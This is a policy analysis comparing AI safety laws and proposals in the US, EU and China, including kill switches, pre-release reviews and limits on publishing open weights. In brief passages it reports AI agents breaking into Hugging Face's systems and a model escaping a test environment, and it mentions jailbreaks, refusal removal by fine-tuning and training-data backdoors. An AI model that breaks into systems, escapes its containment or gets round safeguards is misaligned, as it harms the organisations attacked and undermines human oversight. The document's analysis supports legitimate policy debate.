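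The order would protect potential victims of disasters, but it would burden the developer and every customer it cuts off. State residents could also lose protections, because the July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. That would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The text exempts laws that protect minors, so Adam's Law would survive.

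After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

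The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced on 23 July, is narrower. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to use it. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost over $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without the switch could pay up to $2 million a day.

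Supporters compare the switch to brakes. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their systems will win customers' trust and grow faster. The press release presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic jailbreak, but the bill fits the first better. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has used does not obviously count as either.

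The duty to keep a working switch would also be hard to reconcile with publishing weights, since a developer can't shut down copies that other people run. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control. Without a similar limit, the Kill Switch Act could effectively ban the largest developers from releasing open-weight models.

### Testing and approval before release

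The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing, selling or publishing a model until they joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy and complied with requests for code, training data or weights. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations.

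The bill does not set a standard that models must pass. The department would test how easily a model could cause harm or escape control, then give the developer a report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated could apparently release a model even if the report was alarming. The results would mainly help Congress write permanent rules, and the department would have to recommend some within 360 days, including options for licensing. The programme would end after seven years.

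This makes sense for gathering evidence before choosing a standard. But the bill sets no deadline for testing, provides no appeal and does not specify what a developer may do if the department never starts testing. A developer might argue that it is "participating" once it enrols, while the department might argue that it must first finish the tests. The public would benefit from better knowledge, but developers would face this uncertainty and have to trust the government with their most valuable secrets.

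Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

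The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, which amounts to a requirement for approval. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the longest delay would be about two months plus the time needed to make the changes. The review would protect possible victims of attacks only if it finished on time.

In June, Gottheimer argued that the voluntary framework "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). When he announced his own bill in September, he denied that he wanted to stop AI and said that the aim was to deploy it safely (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

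### A charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposes licensing AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October 2026, is a legislative framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that only Congress could charter an AI company valued at $1 billion or more. A new federal authority would decide on charters for smaller companies, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

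High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Company boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The framework reaches far beyond safety because it is meant to protect workers and smaller competitors as well as the public.

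Jayapal takes the idea of charters from national banks, but a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, grants bank charters. Under her framework, Congress would grant them to AI companies. A company that an agency refuses can usually demand reasons and go to court, but Congress need not give reasons, and nobody can compel it to vote. A firm could therefore lose its right to operate because a bill stalled in committee. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital that trains its own model would need a charter.

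### The European Union: release first, powers afterwards

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing general-purpose models. Developers must meet certain duties when they put a model on the European market, and the European Commission can act if they fail to do so or if the model proves dangerous. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed in August 2026.

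The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission a safety report around the time of release but don't have to wait for a reply.

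A model can stay on sale unless the Commission acts against it. If the Commission becomes concerned, it can demand documents and run its own tests. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

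Open-source developers have lighter duties. If they publish the weights and basic technical information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, they need not prepare the technical documentation that others owe to regulators and to companies building on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk, so developers of the most powerful models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission's power to recall a model is also much less useful once the weights are public, because it can act against the developer but cannot retrieve the copies.

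The Act protects the European public from large-scale harm. Its code of practice lists harmful manipulation of people among the risks developers should assess, which brings the Act closer to protecting users than the American bills. Developers pay for the testing, and European users can lose a model if its developer decides compliance isn't worth the expense.

### China: filing before a public service

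China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model behind them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service in mainland China must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. The filing process works like licensing, because provincial officials test the service before launch and can send the company back to fix it. By late 2025 the authorities had listed more than 600 services. An app that only connects to a model already on the list goes through a lighter registration.

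The technical standard behind the process lists 31 risks. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops companies from passing by making a model refuse everything.

Some of these rules protect users from discrimination, privacy violations and inaccurate output, and providers must try to keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. The first group of risks, however, concerns content that threatens state power, national unity or official values. Restricting this content protects the state and leaves users without answers. The rules set no deadline after which an unanswered application counts as approved, so companies wait for a decision. They exempt models that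 a company or university uses internally, and they do not treat publishing weights as a public service in itself. China's proposed export rules would cover publication separately.

### One model under three sets of rules

| Measure | Who is covered | Who decides, and by what test | Delay before release, and effect of silence | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody approves release | None | The state must go to court to fine a developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
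| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Developers above 10^26 operations | Commerce Secretary; imminent catastrophic risk | None | Hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $500 million in revenue and $100 million in training computation | Homeland Security Secretary; loss of control or serious harm | None | Petition to the Secretary | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
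| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy; no pass mark | No deadline; effect of silence unstated | None in the bill | At least $1 million a day |
| American AI Security Act | Models covered by Commerce Department regulations | NSA; developer carries out its recommendations | 30 to 60 days; release allowed if the government is late | None described in press accounts | None described in press accounts |
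| National AI Charter framework | All AI companies | Congress or a new authority; test not yet written | Charter needed first; no deadline | None described | Civil penalties, amounts unstated |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | European Commission; breach of duties or systemic risk | None; the model stays on sale | EU courts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
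| China's filing rules | Public generative AI services of any size | Cyberspace Administration; content and safety tests | Months in practice; silence means waiting | Ordinary administrative law | Orders to correct or suspend, and fines under other laws |

Suppose Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its American developer earned $400 million last year and $900 million over three years, and has spent $3 billion on AI in those three years.

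If the July version of the FRONTIER Act were in force, the developer would be in the middle group. It would already have a published plan, an auditor for its yearly audits and a statement on file, and it would publish a report on Heron on launch day. It could launch without a waiting period or a licensed verifier. Two months after launch, researchers find a jailbreak that lets Heron write working attacks on hospital networks. The developer would not have to report this as a critical incident, because nobody has stolen the weights or been harmed, and Heron has not escaped the developer's control or deceived it.

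If officials hear of the weakness anyway and judge the risk imminent, they can suspend Heron for up to 45 days and then, with a final order, for 90 more. The bookkeeper who uses Heron for invoices could lose it for four and a half months even if the order is not renewed. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA might have found the weakness before launch, and she would have waited one or two months for a product she did not yet depend on.

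Heron was trained with 20 times the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer would have had to notify the Commission during training, as soon as it knew that Heron would pass the threshold. It would not need approval to launch. If it then ignored a request to restrict the model after the jailbreak, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its annual turnover ($12 million).

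In China, the American developer could not simply open its app to the public. If it published Heron's weights, a Shanghai company could build a chatbot on them, but would have to file the service with regulators and train it to refuse the required questions. An accounting firm in the same city could run Heron for its own staff without filing anything. Of the three, only China has rules for general chatbots that directly address the accuracy of an ordinary tax answer. The American bills do not cover an error that costs the bookkeeper $2,000, and the EU's duties for models mostly do not either.

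### Whether permission favours the largest companies

A review costs about the same for a popular model as for an obscure one, so it is a greater burden on a company with few customers. Suppose a review costs $5 million and takes 60 days. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue can sell its previous model while it waits. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $1 million a day runs out of money before the review ends, even if its model would have passed. Large companies can also help write the standards. When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected him of seeking protection from competitors.

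Supporters reply that few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and that a law can set lighter requirements for smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act does this, and Heron's developer might benefit, since its largest rivals need a verifier and it does not. Published rules also help small firms more than an informal system like the one in 2026, whose framework only selected companies had seen.

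The strength of this reply depends on how the law is drafted. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, so it could cover a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model. The minimum fine of $1 million a day could ruin that firm within weeks, while a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

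Jayapal's framework would restrain the largest firms by separating models from infrastructure. But a start-up would need an act of Congress granting it a charter once its value exceeded $1 billion, and an established company would probably have more lobbyists to help get its own charter passed.

Exempting small developers also creates a risk. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with fewer operations, the department would need a new law to cover it. This problem was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Small developers benefit from the exemption, while the model's potential victims bear the risk.

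### Whether officials can judge a model

Requiring approval works only as well as officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones. There is no agreed test for this, and developers usually know their models much better than any agency does. Unsure officials may reject too many models, because the public notices a disaster they allowed more readily than a benefit they delayed. They may also approve whatever the developer's experts recommend.

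Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have models tested first and a standard chosen later. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers, whom the developers pay, and would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. Part of the industry already disliked this approach in the June draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer told an audience in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

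The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging a model's hacking skills, since its staff break into foreign networks. Its expertise in biology is less obvious, and it would need help from other agencies. An agency can be useful without matching a developer's knowledge, because it can make the developer run the tests, repeat a sample of them, and try attacks based on classified intelligence that the developer has never seen.

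A shortage of staff may limit reviews more than a lack of knowledge. If the NSA had two teams, each needing the full 60 days for a model, they could complete about 12 reviews a year. If developers submitted 20 models, counting substantial modifications, they could release eight without a finished review, because the American AI Security Act allows release when the government is late. Without that clause, developers and their customers would wait for months behind other companies' models. Fees could pay for more reviewers, and Jayapal would fund her authority that way, but the agency would have to recruit them from the same small group of specialists that developers want to hire.

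## Limits on publishing model weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. People who download a model don't receive the host's filters, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals the developer trained into it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American developer Thinking Machines, concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. Thinking Machines has published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

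Officials who decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights therefore have to consider both what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards and what users would lose if the weights stayed private.

### What users gain from open weights

Some users can't send their data to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, gives classified and legally privileged documents as examples. Lawyers and researchers may also need to show a court or regulator exactly how they reached a result. This is easier with a model that runs on their own computers, because it stays the same until they change it.

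Open weights also lower prices. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. A customer with its own copy also does not depend on one supplier, which could raise prices or have to switch a model off, as Anthropic had to in June.

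In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest distributor of open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff asked hosted frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own servers. Mishcon de Reya adds that hosted models also regularly refuse to help security testers who have written permission to attack a client's system.

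Researchers can inspect and alter an open-weight model in ways that a host rarely allows. According to Thinking Machines, such work has shown how shallow models' refusals are. But it may be impossible to verify that a downloaded model contains no "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 planted documents in the training data gave a model a backdoor. There is no public evidence that any government has planted one in a Chinese model.

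Open-weight models can also serve their users badly. The Manhattan Institute reports a 2025 test by a US government centre in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Outsiders could hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often as those built on the American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that one DeepSeek model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. These weaknesses vary by developer, since an open-weight model from OpenAI resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

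### Marginal risk

Most arguments about publishing weights turn on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger in a town where the library has a book on the subject. In simple terms,

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Criminals could do some harm without the released model because they already have other models, search engines and human experts. To estimate how much harm the release would add, testers choose a kind of harm, remove the model's safeguards, and give the altered model and the best available alternatives the same tasks. They then judge how much any extra skill would help a real attacker.

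Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested whether the model knew about hacking and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge. Four outside organisations then tested it too. One of them, Handshake AI, examined how it responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders, a rare example of a review before publication that considered harm to users. Finally, the company trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The altered versions gave no more help than open-weight models that anyone could already download.

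The company chose the testers, had a commercial interest in the answer, and described the results without giving scores. Still, its conclusion was modest, since neither model is among the most capable, and the company considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound would make harmful skills easier to use.

The baseline a regulator chooses can matter as much as the tests. If it disregards gains of less than five points on a 100-point hacking test, and each new open-weight model scores four points more than the last, ten releases in a row will pass and together raise the score by 40 points. The regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed level. But once a foreign developer had published a model above that level, the rule would still stop domestic developers from publishing weaker models that also exceeded it, which would protect nobody.

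### Earlier American decisions

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict open weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes three options: restricting publication, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions in the future.

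NTIA's *Recommendations* proposes that officials monitor each risk by choosing warning signs, setting a threshold for each sign, and preparing possible responses in advance. They would watch closed models especially, because an ability that appears in a closed model will probably reach open-weight models later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway", and any restriction has to come within it.

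Regulators now have less time to act before open models catch up with closed ones. According to UK AI Security Institute figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, the best open Chinese models trail closed frontier models on hacking tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. An agency that needs a year to write a rule would be too late unless it already had most of the rule ready. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

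The Commerce Department tried a narrower control in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule protected companies' secrets from foreign rivals but did not restrict the publication of weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule.

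The voluntary review framework of August 2026 also appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares small open-source developers the delay, but the government gets no early look at these models comparable to its review of closed ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release.

### The dispute of July 2026

By July 2026, the American debate over open-weight models was as much about Chinese models as about openness. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered restricting several Chinese AI companies in 2025, which would effectively have barred American firms from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight frontier models.

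Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that the two American companies were also warning officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspected regulatory capture, in which companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

Two days later, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a prohibition. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, that many people examining a model will find more of its flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points where failure would be disastrous. They want rules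 tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no premature restrictions.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. OpenAI had warned officials about powerful open-weight models only days before, but it could consistently hold both positions if it wanted precautions without a ban. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

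Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in a post published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models. He argued that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would hardly affect criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

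Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish them. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He also fears misuse, so he wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

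Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, because an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' best evidence comes from computer security, where defenders can often repair a flaw within days. Both sides could be right about different fields, which is a reason to assess each danger separately. There is also reason to doubt a rule that waits for "demonstrated harms" in biology, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

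All of these positions suit the businesses of the people who hold them. Anthropic sells hosted access, and free alternatives take some of its customers. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open-weight models, and the chip controls that Amodei wants would cost it sales. These interests are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

### Ways to decide what developers may publish

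The proposals differ in what they ask of developers and in who would pay for the added safety.

| Proposal | Whom it would protect | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing any weights | Possible victims of attacks, if other countries did the same | Everyone who uses or publishes open-weight models |
| Ban on American firms using Chinese weights | American developers, from competition, and firms that might run insecure models | Firms that rely on cheap Chinese models |
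| Mandatory tests above a capability threshold | Possible victims of hacking and biological attacks | Developers of the most capable models, and users who wait |
| Staged access | Owners of vulnerable systems, who can prepare | Users outside the approved groups, who wait |
| Tiered release | Possible victims of the most capable models | Users who must prove who they are or accept hosted access |
| Release after a delay | Owners of vulnerable systems | Users, who get older models |
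| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | Users, from high prices and dependence on Chinese models | Possible victims if evaluators miss a danger, and customers if developers collude |

A blanket ban is the simplest limit to enforce against domestic developers, but it would stop the publication of small models that pose no unusual danger. NTIA noted that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not adopt similar limits. Any ban would also raise the legal question of whether publishing weights is a form of speech.

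Mandatory testing would affect fewer models. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. But it is hard to find a measure of capability that lasts. NTIA observed in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) outperformed an older Llama model with 70 billion on several tests. A size threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Thresholds for general capability also miss some serious harms to third parties, since people make sexual images of children with image generators far smaller than any frontier model.

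Amodei's post does not specify who would run the tests or what result would stop a release. The standard for stopping a release could decide how open-weight developers fare. Suppose an open and a closed model are equally good at hacking once their safeguards are off. If the test takes the closed model's filters and monitoring into account, that model could pass while the open one fails. That would fairly reflect the risk, but it would also amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold the right structure, but thinks AI companies should not set it alone.

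Under staged access, a developer gives more people access to a model as evidence accumulates. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a limited group who use the model through a monitored interface. Approved defenders could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and approved researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access next, and the developer would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. The developer could stop at any stage and reconsider later, because a model may become less dangerous once people fix the flaws it can exploit.

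Thinking Machines sells access at one of these stages through Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models without receiving the weights. The company acknowledges that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Without such a standard, commercial interests could lead a developer to hold a model back indefinitely or rush it through the stages.

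Tiered release sorts models by capability, so developers can publish the weights of weak ones immediately. Özcan and colleagues propose such a system. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that more advanced models should face stricter conditions, and that some weights might eventually go only to verified users. Giving weights to verified users would let a hospital run an advanced model on its own computers, but any recipient could leak them. If 1,000 organisations held the weights and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, and one leak could be enough to make the weights public.

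Delaying publication of a model's weights would give defenders time to use hosted access to find and repair flaws. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers withhold the weights until a model has been in limited use for long enough without substantial harm. The useful length of a delay depends on how soon foreign developers publish comparable models. If Chinese companies publish equally capable models within seven months, the last five months of an American developer's twelve-month delay would not help defenders, while its users would make do with older models or switch to Chinese ones.

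The Manhattan Institute wants more open releases. Leading American developers have asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes that any company using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could decline the exemption and keep their weights private.

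The proposal responds to a shift in the market toward Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to companies that want to copy the developer's best work. It thinks few models may meet all three conditions. A fixed release schedule could also put pressure on evaluators to pass a model, since failing it would break a promise to customers.

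### China's draft export catalogue

Chinese export rules could change the supply of open-weight models more than any American proposal, because Chinese developers publish so many of the strongest ones. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal would ban the export of AI tools for attacking infrastructure, but its licensing rules matter more for open-weight models because they would cover the weights, source code and architecture of large models.

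A model would fall under these rules if it met any one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft by a newsletter on Chinese technology:

- training that took at least 10^26 operations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, also reads them as alternatives. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) was less clear. It linked the size threshold to training on "important data", which Akin treats as a separate ground for control.

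It makes a large difference whether a rule covers models that exceed any of its limits or only those that exceed all of them. ChinaTalk reports that as of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. But four had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many build models that use only a small part of their weights for each task. Such models need less computation to train than their size suggests, so a limit on size covers them but a limit on operations does not.

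The top-ten threshold is the hardest to predict. The draft doesn't say who would rank the models, and a model could qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. A cheap, popular model of average ability might therefore need a licence.

According to Akin, the draft would let foreign customers use a covered model through an app or a programming interface without a licence, because the ministry does not count this as an export. Putting the model on infrastructure abroad would count, so the developer would need a licence before an American cloud host could run the model in Ohio. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies deploying models on their own servers abroad might receive a licence automatically.

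Weights that are already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry promises a fast procedure for covered models that have not yet been published. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites a ministry spokesperson who said that open-source technology would receive immediate clearance on filing. Alex Colville, an analyst in the same report, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If officials can refuse clearance, developers would need permission to publish weights; otherwise, the rule would only require disclosure. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final.

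The consultation closed on 15 November, and the catalogue was still a draft in early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a Korean law firm's note of 1 December, says the final scope had yet to be determined, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the catalogue a proposed amendment on 3 December. But exporters have already had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including those under way but unfinished. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

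The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, but ChinaTalk believes the licensing rules for frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Either way, the rules protect the Chinese state and its companies, and foreign users and hosts would bear much of the burden. Shivam notes that Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Qwen could keep the models they have but would face uncertainty about new ones.

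The strictest option that officials were discussing in July was to keep the most capable models inside the country, and the draft is milder than that, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

### What Chinese developers have already changed

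Some Chinese developers have taken precautions before the rules are final. Tencent changed Hy4, and Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other organisations. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

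The draft catalogue probably explains part of this, but Z.AI acted two months before the ministry published it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Developers may therefore have had their own safety concerns as well as an interest in pleasing regulators.

Removing a dangerous skill from a model before release is more promising than training the model to refuse, because people who download it then have less dangerous ability to unlock. Thinking Machines cites research in which filtering documents about weapons out of the training data reduced dangerous abilities and left unrelated ones intact. The company thinks filtering may work in biology, where much of the knowledge comes from specific experiments, but warns that a capable model might work out what the developer withheld. Hacking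 may be harder to separate, since it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the approach offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk. The approach also leaves legitimate security testers with a weaker tool.

Users lose more when a developer withholds the weights, as Alibaba did with the full version of its latest Qwen model. A hospital that runs an older Qwen model on its own servers can keep using it for as long as it likes, but to use the full version of the new one, it will have to send its data to someone else's computers.

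## Limits on companies that host or distribute copied models

Suppose the developer of an AI model called Heron publishes its weights in March, and in May researchers find that an altered version can break into hospital networks. The developer deletes its listing, but thousands of people already have copies, and no order can retrieve them. A government can still give orders to the companies that help people find, run or pay for a model, and it can decide what its own agencies buy. Most of these orders would protect the hospitals and their patients. The burden would fall on companies and on people who use Heron lawfully.

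### Where an order can still take effect

| Control point | What an order would require | Who would probably comply | Who would not | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Delete Heron and its altered versions, and refuse new uploads | Hugging Face and other sites with staff or income in the country | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks, and people who already have a copy | Researchers and small firms that want the weights |
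| Cloud hosts | Stop offering Heron, and stop customers from running it on rented machines | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller domestic hosts | Hosts abroad, and customers who hide what they run | Businesses without their own machines |
| App stores | Remove apps that use Heron | Apple and Google | Websites, and people who install apps from elsewhere | App makers and their users |
| Payment services | Refuse payments to anyone who sells access to Heron | Banks and card companies | Sites that charge nothing or take cryptocurrency | Paid hosts, including any that a bank misjudges |
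| Business customers | Stop using Heron and remove it from products | Firms with auditors and a reputation to protect | Criminals, and firms unaware that a supplier uses it | Firms that must find a replacement |
| Public purchasing | Keep Heron out of agencies' systems and contracts | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone outside government | Agencies and taxpayers |

A download site can easily find exact copies of Heron, but fine-tuned versions are harder to find because their files differ. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a page describing the model, but developers rarely disclosed in a standard way how other models had shaped theirs, for example through distillation. A site ordered to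 remove models derived from Heron would have to rely on what uploaders disclose or test the models itself.

A cloud host knows which models it offers ready to use, so it could withdraw Heron within hours. Many hosts also rent out plain machines on which customers install whatever they like. To keep Heron off those, the host would have to inspect customers' files, and some customers rent such machines to keep their files private.

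Orders to app stores can restrict access to a developer's chatbot more easily than access to its model weights. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended while it looked into the company's handling of personal data. During the suspension, existing users could keep using the app, the website still worked, and anyone could download DeepSeek's weights. The app returned to the stores in April.

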